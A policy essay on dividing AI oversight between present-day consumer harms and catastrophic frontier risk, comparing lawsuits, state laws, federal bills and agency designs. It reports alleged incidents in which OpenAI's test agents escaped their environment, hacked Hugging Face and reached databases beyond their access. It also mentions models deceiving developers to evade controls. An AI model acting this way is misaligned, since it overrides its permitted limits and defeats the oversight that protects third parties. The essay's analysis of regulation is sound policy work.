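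The FTC also combines both kinds of oversight in a small way, since the same consumer-protection staff would handle a misleading claim about loss of control of AI and an ordinary scam. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. The commission does not usually disclose how many people work on an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI cases have taken lawyers away from fraud.

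### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the first to go to court. In September his office announced an investigation of the break-in, and at the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

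The suit by the California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). Public nuisance, a much older doctrine, lets officials ask a court to end a danger to a whole community, such as a polluted river. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing models is such a danger.

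The complaint's central allegation is that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable". According to Bonta, OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it sells but deliberately removes them or leaves them out when it trains and experiments with models. OpenAI told the public that it ran these experiments under strict control. But in the weeks before the break-in, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment, and it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

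Bonta also alleges that the incident was one of many. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In other cases, agents gained access to foreign government databases that held health information, and to critical parts of OpenAI's systems. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

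OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and shared information with Bonta's office. Pusateri makes a fair point about the industry, but it is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

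Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the suit also seeks damages, but the complaint's title does not mention damages, and the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for them.

The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If it instead counted every Californian who relied on a misleading safety promise, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI could therefore owe far more for a misleading sentence on a popular web page than for losing control of a model. The formula suits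 ordinary consumer cases, where a practice usually does more harm the more customers it reaches, but it is a poor measure of how close a test came to disaster.

That leaves the order to change practices as the most important remedy for catastrophic risk. Bonta is using a consumer law partly to prevent a catastrophe. Barmann reports that the state fears interference with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

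### The same laws, for both kinds of harm

Other plaintiffs have used much the same laws to sue over very different harms. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight, and causes behavioural addiction. The complaint has ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and its legal theories include public nuisance.

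In November, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) asks a California court to stop practices that could lead to a catastrophe.

| Action | Harm at issue | Law | What the government or plaintiffs seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Safety incidents, safeguards and privacy | Federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Documents and testimony, as a possible step towards a case |
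| California's suit | Loss of control during testing | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Changed practices, penalties and profits |
| Florida's suit | Harm to ChatGPT users, including children | Trade practices law, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | Changed practices, damages, profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Advocacy groups' suit | Incidents so far and future catastrophe | Unfair Competition Law | A court order, with no money |

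State attorney general's offices are the closest the US has to a single agency overseeing both present-day AI harms and catastrophic risks. The California complaint lists eight lawyers under Attorney General Bonta's name, including Nicklas Akers, who has led the office's consumer-protection section, and Stacey Schesser, who has led its privacy unit. Working on OpenAI's test environment leaves them less time for cases against data brokers or dishonest lenders.

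There is little sign so far that frontier incidents have drawn state attorneys general away from present-day harms. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users when California sued over the break-in. If anything, present-day harms get more attention, although the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much work each one takes. Attorneys general also have reasons to keep pursuing these harms, since most are elected and a parent whose child has been harmed is a more persuasive witness than the operator of a website that an AI agent broke into.

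### What consumer law can reach before harm occurs

As written, these laws allow action before a disaster. The FTC can act on a practice that is "likely to cause" injury, and a California court can stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But it is hard to say how broadly these phrases apply, as an old case about medical records shows.

In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, after a file on about 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network. There was no proof that anybody had misused the file. The commission reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. A federal appeals court suspended the order that year, doubting that the word "likely" in the statute could cover injuries with a low probability. In 2018 the court threw out the order for a different reason. The order required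 LabMD to run a reasonable security programme but did not specify what the company must do or stop doing.

Both problems would come up in a frontier case, because a catastrophe may be both very large and improbable. Suppose that an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, but few judges would call the epidemic likely. Bonta has a much easier argument about cyberattacks. OpenAI has already lost control more than 80 times, so he can describe another incident as likely without any theory about superintelligence. He would have no similar record of small incidents to cite for a model that might help with a pathogen.

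The LabMD order also suggests that remedies may be hard to specify. No established standard exists for containing hundreds of AI agents, so Bonta's lawyers will have to propose specific measures, and a judge with no technical staff will have to decide whether they are adequate. Barmann quotes Bonta comparing AI to "a car or a toy", which companies may not build or test without proper safeguards, but regulators have spent decades writing standards for cars and toys that a judge can look up.

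Consumer law also gives officials no regular way to see what companies are doing. The FTC and Bonta can demand documents once they suspect something, but a developer does not have to show them a model before release. They learned about the break-in after it happened. A deception case also depends on a promise, so a developer that said nothing about how it tests its models would be harder to sue than one that published a detailed safety policy and failed to follow it. If such cases become common, lawyers may advise developers to say less about their safety practices.

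The advocacy groups' suit tests the limits of the law further. It starts with a few small incidents, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes warnings of catastrophe from the companies' leaders, including an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". These statements are good evidence that the executives knew of a danger, but weaker evidence of its size, since nobody can check the estimate.

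Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. They may be able to, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to deal with a threat to its mission. They would then be asking one state judge to restrict five of the world's leading AI developers, a decision legislators have so far avoided.

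### Which state offices have which job

The new state laws on frontier models assign oversight to offices that do not handle discrimination or privacy. California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which prepares the state for earthquakes and wildfires. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services.

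| Task | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports of frontier incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 |
| Discrimination at work | Civil Rights Department | Division of Human Rights |
| Privacy | California Privacy Protection Agency | Attorney general |
| Suing frontier developers for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

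California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York requires similar plans, but its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

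The other offices have been adding their own rules, and they have not had to share staff with the work on SB 53. In October 2025, California's Civil Rights Department began applying regulations that specify how discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. From January 2027, state privacy rules will require businesses to tell people when they use automated technology for important decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and in many cases to let them opt out.

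The division left a gap in July. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has begun to happen. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company in which nobody was injured does not clearly fit any of these.

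State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have covered models that autonomously did things no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm. The July incident might not have met even that test, but OpenAI would have had more reason to report it.

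Bonta's lawyers had to subpoena information. A reporting duty would have been cheaper for the state and probably faster. The Office of Emergency Services had no duty to act, and its staff are not AI specialists. Its position fits Lee's warning that an agency may treat a new duty as marginal to its core mission.

New York's choice of its Department of Financial Services looks more promising in one respect, because the department already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers and is used to examining reluctant companies. But it supervises both the financial soundness of those companies and how they treat their customers, so the frontier office will join a department that already has the two missions of Britain's old Financial Services Authority.

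Separate offices do not guarantee that anyone enforces the rules on present-day harms. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have independent auditors check certain hiring tools for bias, and the city's consumer department enforces this. The department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. In a 2025 review, the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had not lost staff to a catastrophic-risk team. It relied mainly on complaints, and applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

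Politicians can also weaken a mission that has its own agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group, and the commission then decided to close such complaints. Biased software usually discriminates in this way, because few companies instruct a program to reject Black applicants. So enforcement against most algorithmic discrimination at work now depends on state offices and private lawsuits.

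### Three bills for a federal regulator

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
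|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Form | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive power | None: no binding federal safety standards | Release only after approval | Binding standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
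| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the bills. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced its first version in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, and that version already focused on catastrophic risk. It included independent audits, incident reports and duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

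The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so it would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in much more clearly than the EU AI Act does. Under the act, CAISI, the renamed US safety institute, could require human oversight and limit how quickly capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

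The draft's weaknesses are its slow start and CAISI's small staff. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. CAISI has roughly 30 employees, enough to place six inside each of the five companies that the advocacy groups are suing, but only if none stayed to write the standards.

These proposals barely address present-day harms. Hashim and colleagues describe no duty in any of them to deal with discrimination, privacy or ordinary consumer fraud. The closest provision is the SAFE AI Act's rule that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent defrauded a pensioner without being told to, the pensioner might be able to sue the developer. Courts would handle such cases, so the new regulator would need no staff for them.

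The comparison also does not mention any transfer of work from the FTC. A new law does not normally cancel an older one that it does not mention, so the FTC could still pursue a developer for misleading claims about a model that Commerce had approved. OpenAI, for example, might then have to explain the same incident to Commerce, the FTC and several states.

Approval could also make consumer cases harder to win. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that federal officials had approved after a full review, because the federal statute barred additional state requirements. That outcome is less likely for AI under the three bills, since all of them leave stronger state laws in place. But a company would still tell a jury that government experts had examined and approved its model.

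The bills would put a regulator of frontier models in the Commerce Department, under a politician whose job is largely to promote American business. Britain had a similar arrangement for offshore safety before the Piper Alpha disaster. The bills would keep the two AI safety missions apart, but they would combine one of them with business promotion, the job most likely to conflict with it.

### The White House's SI Force and the fight over state law

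Until Congress acts, the White House is setting some requirements itself. Its SI Force (apparently for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term since September) has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This gets outsiders into the companies quickly, but it is easy to undo, because a president who loses interest can change the SI Force's tasks as easily as Lutnick changed the safety institute's. The deadline applies to frontier developers, so a company that sells a biased hiring tool built on someone else's model faces no new requirement.

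Whether federal law should override state law matters at least as much for present-day harms as the choice of agency. If Congress created a strong regulator for frontier AI and in exchange cancelled state AI laws, victims of discrimination could lose protection even if no federal agency was reorganized. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a plan to override state laws on AI risks. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that they were particularly worried about children.

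The idea returned in June 2026, when Trahan and Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill was still meant to set uniform national standards. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping the override may have lost the bill Republican support, which it would need to become law under a Republican president. If Republicans ask for the override in return for backing a frontier regulator, supporters of the bills will have to decide how much state protection to give up.

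### A joint letter to the Senate

The groups that would have to make that choice have so far acted together. On 16 September 2026 a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, about the AI legislation senators were drafting. The signatories included groups that work mainly for consumers and families (Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media) and groups that work mainly on risks from advanced AI (the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund).

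They asked for binding, government-written safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and evaluations of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The catastrophic-risk groups signed on to this last demand, which would protect the state laws that much of the work on present-day harms depends on.

The letter suggests that the two constituencies do not see attention as a fixed sum. If they did, consumer groups would have had no reason to help bring a rival danger to the Senate's notice. The letter is the kind of agreement without shared reasons that Stix and Maas proposed. The advocacy groups' suit in California is further evidence, and stronger in one way, because litigation takes money as well as a signature. Its plaintiffs include the child-safety group Heat Initiative, as well as Public Citizen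 and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both signed the letter.

But the coalition did not have to divide anything, because its members asked Congress for more regulation of frontier models without saying how many staff a new agency should have or what those staff should do first. Groups that thought the emphasis was wrong could decline to sign. The letter lists child safety rules for chatbots among several further measures that deserve attention, not among its minimum demands, and it does not mention discrimination. Consumer groups may have accepted this because the summer's incidents had given them a rare chance to win binding rules of any kind. If senators later offered those rules without the protection for state law, the consumer groups would have more to lose than their partners.

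## Designs for one agency, two agencies or something between

The coalition's letter left open who should do which job, but anyone drafting a law must decide. Some published proposals would create one regulator for all AI, some would create one for frontier models alone, and others would assign different kinds of risk to different bodies. Legislators can also soften any of these choices with rules about money, staff and consultation.

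### One regulator for all AI

In June 2022, Canada's government proposed a single national law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. A minister would have enforced its rules on "high-impact" systems to protect both safety and human rights, according to AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The law firm Dentons says a new AI and Data Commissioner would have advanced AI policy, taught the public about the Act and helped to enforce it.

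The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, makes the clearest argument for a central regulator in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024). Like Hadfield, the group thinks that regulators of single industries are poorly placed to oversee general-purpose models. It adds that new models arrive quickly and might escape control. In its view, a central regulator could check such models before release, reduce duplicate work across government, and deal with new abilities that no existing agency covers.

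These are good reasons to have somebody examine general-purpose models, but weaker reasons to put the same body in charge of hiring discrimination, which other agencies already handle. The Center also favoured sorting models into tiers by capability, with heavier duties for the most capable. A crude program that rejects applicants from certain postcodes would fall into the lowest tier, so the regulator would treat it as a low priority from the start.

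The AI Now Institute notes that US agencies already have authority over particular uses of AI, so a new agency would have to take over some of their work or share it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. The new agency would need medical experts to take over that work, but leaving it with the FDA would mean the country still had several AI regulators. The institute adds that the risks of AI depend heavily on where people use it, which favours regulation by officials who know settings such as hospitals and workplaces.

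Canadian critics objected mainly to who would hold the power. One witness told Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the ministry responsible was promoting and investing in AI while writing the rules for it. The witness also thought the Act focused too much on harm to individuals and too little on harm to groups. KYE Protocol's *AIDA* reports that the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In 2026 another witness, in a transcript from Government of Canada Publications, advised against reviving it and called it a rushed response that largely copied the EU. The Act never took effect, so it provides no evidence on whether one regulator would have neglected either mission.

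### A regulator for frontier models only

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for a narrower regime, arguing that frontier models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and copies can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building. To enforce the standards, a government could set up a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, or require a licence to deploy, and perhaps to develop, a frontier model.

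Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and they intended frontier regulation to "complement and bolster" those efforts. But the building blocks they proposed do not reserve money or staff for present-day harms. They also left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. In 2023 they did not think models already in use posed severe risks to public safety, a judgement that is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

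ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a complete agency. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would move the US safety institute out of the Commerce Department, where the three bills before Congress would leave it, and put it under a panel of commissioners from both parties. Companies would need up to three licences:

- a training licence for models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train
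- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second
- an application licence for products built on a licensed model

A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a little over three years to train a model at the 10²⁵ threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities too slow to train a frontier model in any useful time. The regulator could also ban certain abilities in models below the thresholds, and a board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

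ControlAI leaves most present-day harms to other regulators. To get an application licence, a developer would have to declare what its product was for and which sectors would use it, then seek any approvals those sectors require. A maker of hiring tools would still answer to the equality authority. The licences could help that authority if it could see them, because it currently has no list of the hiring tools that run on a particular model.

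ControlAI and the AI Now Institute disagree about how to fund the regulator. ControlAI would charge fees to the companies being regulated and cites the FDA as a proven example, but the AI Now Institute treats the FDA as a warning. By one 2022 estimate, fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work, and the FDA negotiates with the industry over how to spend them.

Carrigan and Poole find little systematic evidence that such fees make a regulator lenient, and they think the effect depends on how the fees are designed. The Minerals Management Service, for instance, kept fees from leases that were not yet producing oil, so it had a financial reason to refuse permission to drill. A frontier regulator that earned money only when it granted a licence would have the opposite incentive. An annual charge on every developer would avoid both problems, although a regulator with only five or six large payers would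 still have reason to worry if one of them threatened to leave the country.

### Separate bodies for separate risks

In February 2026 a Canadian member of Parliament asked a panel of four academics to say who could legally stop an AI system at once if it caused serious harm the next morning. None of them could, according to the transcript in the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026). The member then asked whether Canada had an independent authority to oversee AI, and Taylor Owen of McGill University said it did not.

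Owen said Canada could set up a single body to regulate many kinds of AI, as he said the EU had done. He thought it more likely that countries would give safety powers to different regulators, each suited to a type of AI and the sector that uses it. He said the risks "need to be treated as fundamentally different". In his view, an online-harms regulator should deal with the AI products that people use every day, while existing authorities should deal with risks to the health-care and financial systems.

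Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* recommended a Digital Safety Commission for social media and consumer-facing AI, with power to demand data, audit algorithms and impose penalties. An ombudsperson inside the commission would help people seek redress. To address the main drawback of separate bodies, Owen also wanted a central office to coordinate digital policy, and he wanted the commission, the privacy commissioner and the competition authority to be able to share data.

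The plan is much less developed for catastrophic risk. When the same member of Parliament asked about superintelligence, Owen said some form of emergency blocking might be possible but this was outside his expertise. He argued persuasively that a chatbot's effect on a teenager and a runaway model need different treatment, but that leaves the member's original question unanswered.

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to the consumer side as well. He argued that Canada's earlier online-harms bill failed largely because it tried to cover too much, and that adding chatbots would repeat the mistake. He also worried about companies monitoring private conversations, and preferred a specific law requiring them to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from Owen's research centre, the Centre for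 Media, Technology and Democracy, argues that ministers should stop treating online harms and AI consumer safety as separate policy files.

The government broadly followed Owen on chatbots. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, which would give the companies behind chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said in rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details.

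Britain divides the work among existing regulators. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator in a June 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation.

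The drawback is that a harm can fall outside every regulator's remit. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked regulators about such gaps, one replied that it had the powers it needed where a harm involved personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it covers only its own sector. Discrimination by a hiring tool often involves personal data, but using a model to learn how to attack a hospital may not.

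### Rules inside a single agency

A legislature that prefers one agency can write both missions into its statute as equal objectives and require a report on each. This costs little and gives campaigners a basis for lawsuits, but it can take decades to work. In 1960 Congress told the US Forest Service to manage its land for wildlife and recreation as well as timber. Biber finds that timber remained dominant for decades. The Service's foresters had trained to produce timber, and the Service was slow to collect information about anything else. It changed substantially only in the late 1980s and 1990s, as lawsuits put pressure on it and its staff became more varied.

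Congress can also make the most contested decisions itself. In 1964 it took away the Forest Service's power to create or abolish wilderness areas, and it has since had to pass dozens of laws to add areas or change their rules. A legislature could ban a particular AI capability, as the EU did with "nudification", but it could hardly vote on each new model.

Ring-fencing works faster than a new objective. Suppose the law in the 100-staff example reserves 30 posts for each mission and lets the director place the other 40. In the quiet year, 70 people would work on present-day harms and 30 on catastrophic risk, instead of 83 and 17. After the power-grid attack, the split would be 40 and 60, the same as without the rule. If the two missions are equally valuable, the reserved posts recover about 70% of what the agency loses through its lopsided split in the quiet year.

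Reserving 50 posts for each mission would recover all of it, but then the director could not move anyone between them during an emergency. Reserved posts also don't guarantee good people. A director could obey the law and still give the posts to the weakest staff, or leave them empty because the pay is too low to attract evaluators.

Each mission could also have its own deputy head, with a separate reporting line and the right to address the legislature directly. Carrigan and Poole describe protections that would strengthen such a post, including a fixed term and a rule against dismissal without good cause. The deputy for catastrophic risk could then say publicly that evaluators were leaving and nobody was replacing them. But a minister would find it harder to remove a deputy who was doing the job badly, and two protected deputies might spend much of their time fighting each other. When the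 US State Department reorganised, differences in professional norms and employee appraisals caused resentment, and some employees felt their role had shrunk.

How an agency sees its purpose can matter as much as how it is organised. Carrigan and Poole cite a comparison of Britain's Financial Services Authority with the Bank of Israel's supervision department, both of which had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. The public pressed both to focus on how banks treated customers. The Israeli supervisors resisted because they saw their job as keeping banks sound, while the British regulator embraced the change. The British regulator also used a risk formula that was supposed to make its priorities technical and neutral, but the formula contributed to its neglect of soundness. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake by scoring every case on one scale, because someone still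 has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of disaster against a thousand proven injuries.

New procedures can change an agency's culture by changing whom it hires. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects, and some hired biologists and other specialists to do it. Biber thinks these specialists may have mattered more than the documents they wrote. Similarly, a frontier unit that had to assess discrimination in every model it tested would need people who could do that work. But such procedures create a lot of paperwork, and managers can put the new specialists in an office where they have no influence. By 2002 agencies were producing about 500 full environmental statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber finds that the procedure worked best where courts or the public kept pressure on the agencies.

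### Help and scrutiny from another agency

Separate agencies need some way to influence each other's decisions, and the mildest is a duty to consult. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses US hydroelectric dams, used to focus mainly on approving them quickly. In 1986 Congress told it to give more weight to comments from fish and wildlife agencies, and it then attached more environmental conditions to its licences. A frontier regulator could likewise be required to ask the equality authority for its views on a model and answer them in writing. The regulator could still decide without following them, and Biber notes that agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other.

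A veto is harder to ignore. Under the US Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that might harm a protected species, and citizens can sue to enforce the law. A 1992 study counted more than 73,000 consultations over five years. About 130 found that a project might threaten a species' survival, and 18 projects were stopped, or about one for every 4,000 consultations. But the law can stop very large projects. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam to protect a species of fish, although the dam was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million. Congress later exempted it from the law.

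Giving several agencies a veto can bring decisions to a halt. When the Port of Oakland in California wanted to dredge San Francisco Bay to expand, it needed permission from several agencies, each focused on a single goal. After several years of reviews and lawsuits, it was still unclear whether and how the port could dredge. An AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. A veto over AI decisions would therefore need a short deadline, and an order to contain an immediate danger would have to take effect before that deadline passed.

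A shared technical evaluator would let two regulators share scarce staff while making their own decisions. Britain has part of this arrangement. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government wants to regulate most AI at the point of use, alongside the AI Security Institute's research on frontier risks. But the institute has stopped focusing on bias, so an equality regulator cannot count on it for bias testing, which that regulator would most want.

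The main drawback is that the regulators would compete for the evaluator's time. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) examines bodies that coordinate the work of several members. Such bodies can act as a kind of back office and prevent duplicated effort, but members with more resources are likely to dominate the common agenda. If regulators paid for each test, the richer one would take up most of the evaluator's time, and the crowding out that could happen within a single agency would happen at the evaluator instead. The law would need to guarantee each regulator a share of that time. Stix also warns that new institutions are hard to change once established, so the law should set a date for reviewing the shares.

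Regulators could also share an intake for incident reports. A company or member of the public would file one report, and a small staff would send it to each body that might need it. The company would not have to work out which of four laws applied, and regulators could compare consumers' complaints with developers' reports. However, one misjudgement by the staff could keep a case from all of the bodies, and a database of frontier incidents would attract hackers.

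A less expensive option is a duty to refer, which would require any regulator that finds a problem outside its remit to pass it on within a few days and get an acknowledgement. Cautious officials might then forward everything, leaving the receiving agency to sort through hundreds of irrelevant files. Some overlap between remits is therefore useful. Carrigan and Poole cite research suggesting that duplication can protect the public when one agency fails.

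### One model with two problems

Suppose a developer releases a new general-purpose model, and 40 companies build hiring tools on it. The model gives lower scores to applicants with African names than to other applicants with identical CVs. It can also guide a moderately skilled hacker through an attack on a hospital's computers. Three possible designs for overseeing this model are one agency with both missions, two agencies (here called the harms agency and the frontier agency), and the same two agencies with a shared evaluator.

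A university researcher reports the discrimination, and the developer reports the hacking ability. In the single agency, both reports reach people who answer to the same director, although the staff who handle discrimination may not be cleared to read the hacking results. With two agencies, the researcher writes to the harms agency and the developer writes to the frontier agency. The developer's safety file might contain a page on bias that nobody at the frontier agency has a reason to read. A shared evaluator would find both problems if its standard tests covered them, but it would need advance permission to tell both agencies.

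**Testing.** In this example, the government employs ten evaluators. Confirming the hacking ability takes 30 person-weeks, and confirming the discrimination takes 10. In the single agency, the director puts hacking first. In the two-agency design, each agency has five evaluators. The shared evaluator reserves half its staff for each agency but lets either agency use the other's idle staff. In the last column, another model with dangerous hacking abilities arrives at the end of week 3 and also needs 30 person-weeks of testing.

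| Design | Hacking result | Discrimination result | Discrimination result if another dangerous model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 7 |
| Two agencies | Week 6 | Week 2 | Week 2 |
| Two agencies with a shared evaluator | Week 4 | Week 2 | Week 2 |

The single agency produces the hacking result fastest, but each new emergency further delays the discrimination test. Separate teams protect the discrimination test from these delays but double the wait for the hacking result. The shared evaluator does well because of its rule about reserved staff. A single agency could adopt the same rule, but its director might be able to suspend it in a busy month. If a shared evaluator did that, a second agency would complain. The figures also depend on every evaluator being able to do either test. If only four of the ten evaluators understood hacking, the shared evaluator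 would lose most of its advantage.

The hacking result justifies suspending the model. In the single agency, the director can suspend it and address the hiring tools in the same order. But the suspension also shuts down the 40 tools, so the director may be tempted to close the discrimination case even though the people the tools already rejected have received nothing.

With two agencies, the frontier agency suspends the model for its own reasons. Overnight the 40 companies switch to an older model that nobody has checked for bias, so the harms agency is now investigating products that have changed. The agencies might also give the developer contradictory orders, one to alter the model at once and the other to preserve it as evidence. A shared evaluator could keep a secure copy of the original and test the older model too, but each agency would still make its own decision. If they had to consult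 each other first, the suspension could come too late to help the hospital.

The developer retrains the model to refuse hacking requests and asks to release it again. Retraining might also change how the model scores CVs, for better or worse. A single agency can repeat both tests, if its director still cares about harms in hiring. With two agencies, the frontier agency will repeat the hacking test but has no duty to test CV scoring, and the harms agency may not even know that the model has changed. This is the problem that two agencies are most likely to miss. A shared evaluator can prevent it only if it must run both sets of tests after every substantial change to a model.

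### Measures that would reveal crowding out

Under any of these designs, a government might not know whether one mission was getting too few resources. Totals for the whole agency would hide the shortage, so an auditor would need separate figures for each mission from the day the agency opened.

| Measure, for each mission | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and spending | One mission shrinks as the other grows | The shrinking mission has less work to do |
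| Cases opened | Cases fall while complaints hold steady | Staff have chosen fewer, larger cases |
| Time to action | Delays grow on one mission only | Its cases have become more complex |
| Evaluations published | Results on one subject stop appearing | The results are too dangerous to publish |

Staff figures should count days worked on each mission, because evaluators and lawyers may belong to one mission on paper but spend most of the year on the other. Unfilled posts should be listed separately. If both missions are short of people, as at the EU AI Office, the problem is probably recruitment rather than one mission crowding out the other.

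Managers can inflate counts of cases, just as they can inflate counts of tests, so it helps if the agency publishes what it turned away. The EU AI Office, for example, could easily publish how many requests from national authorities it declined and on what subjects.

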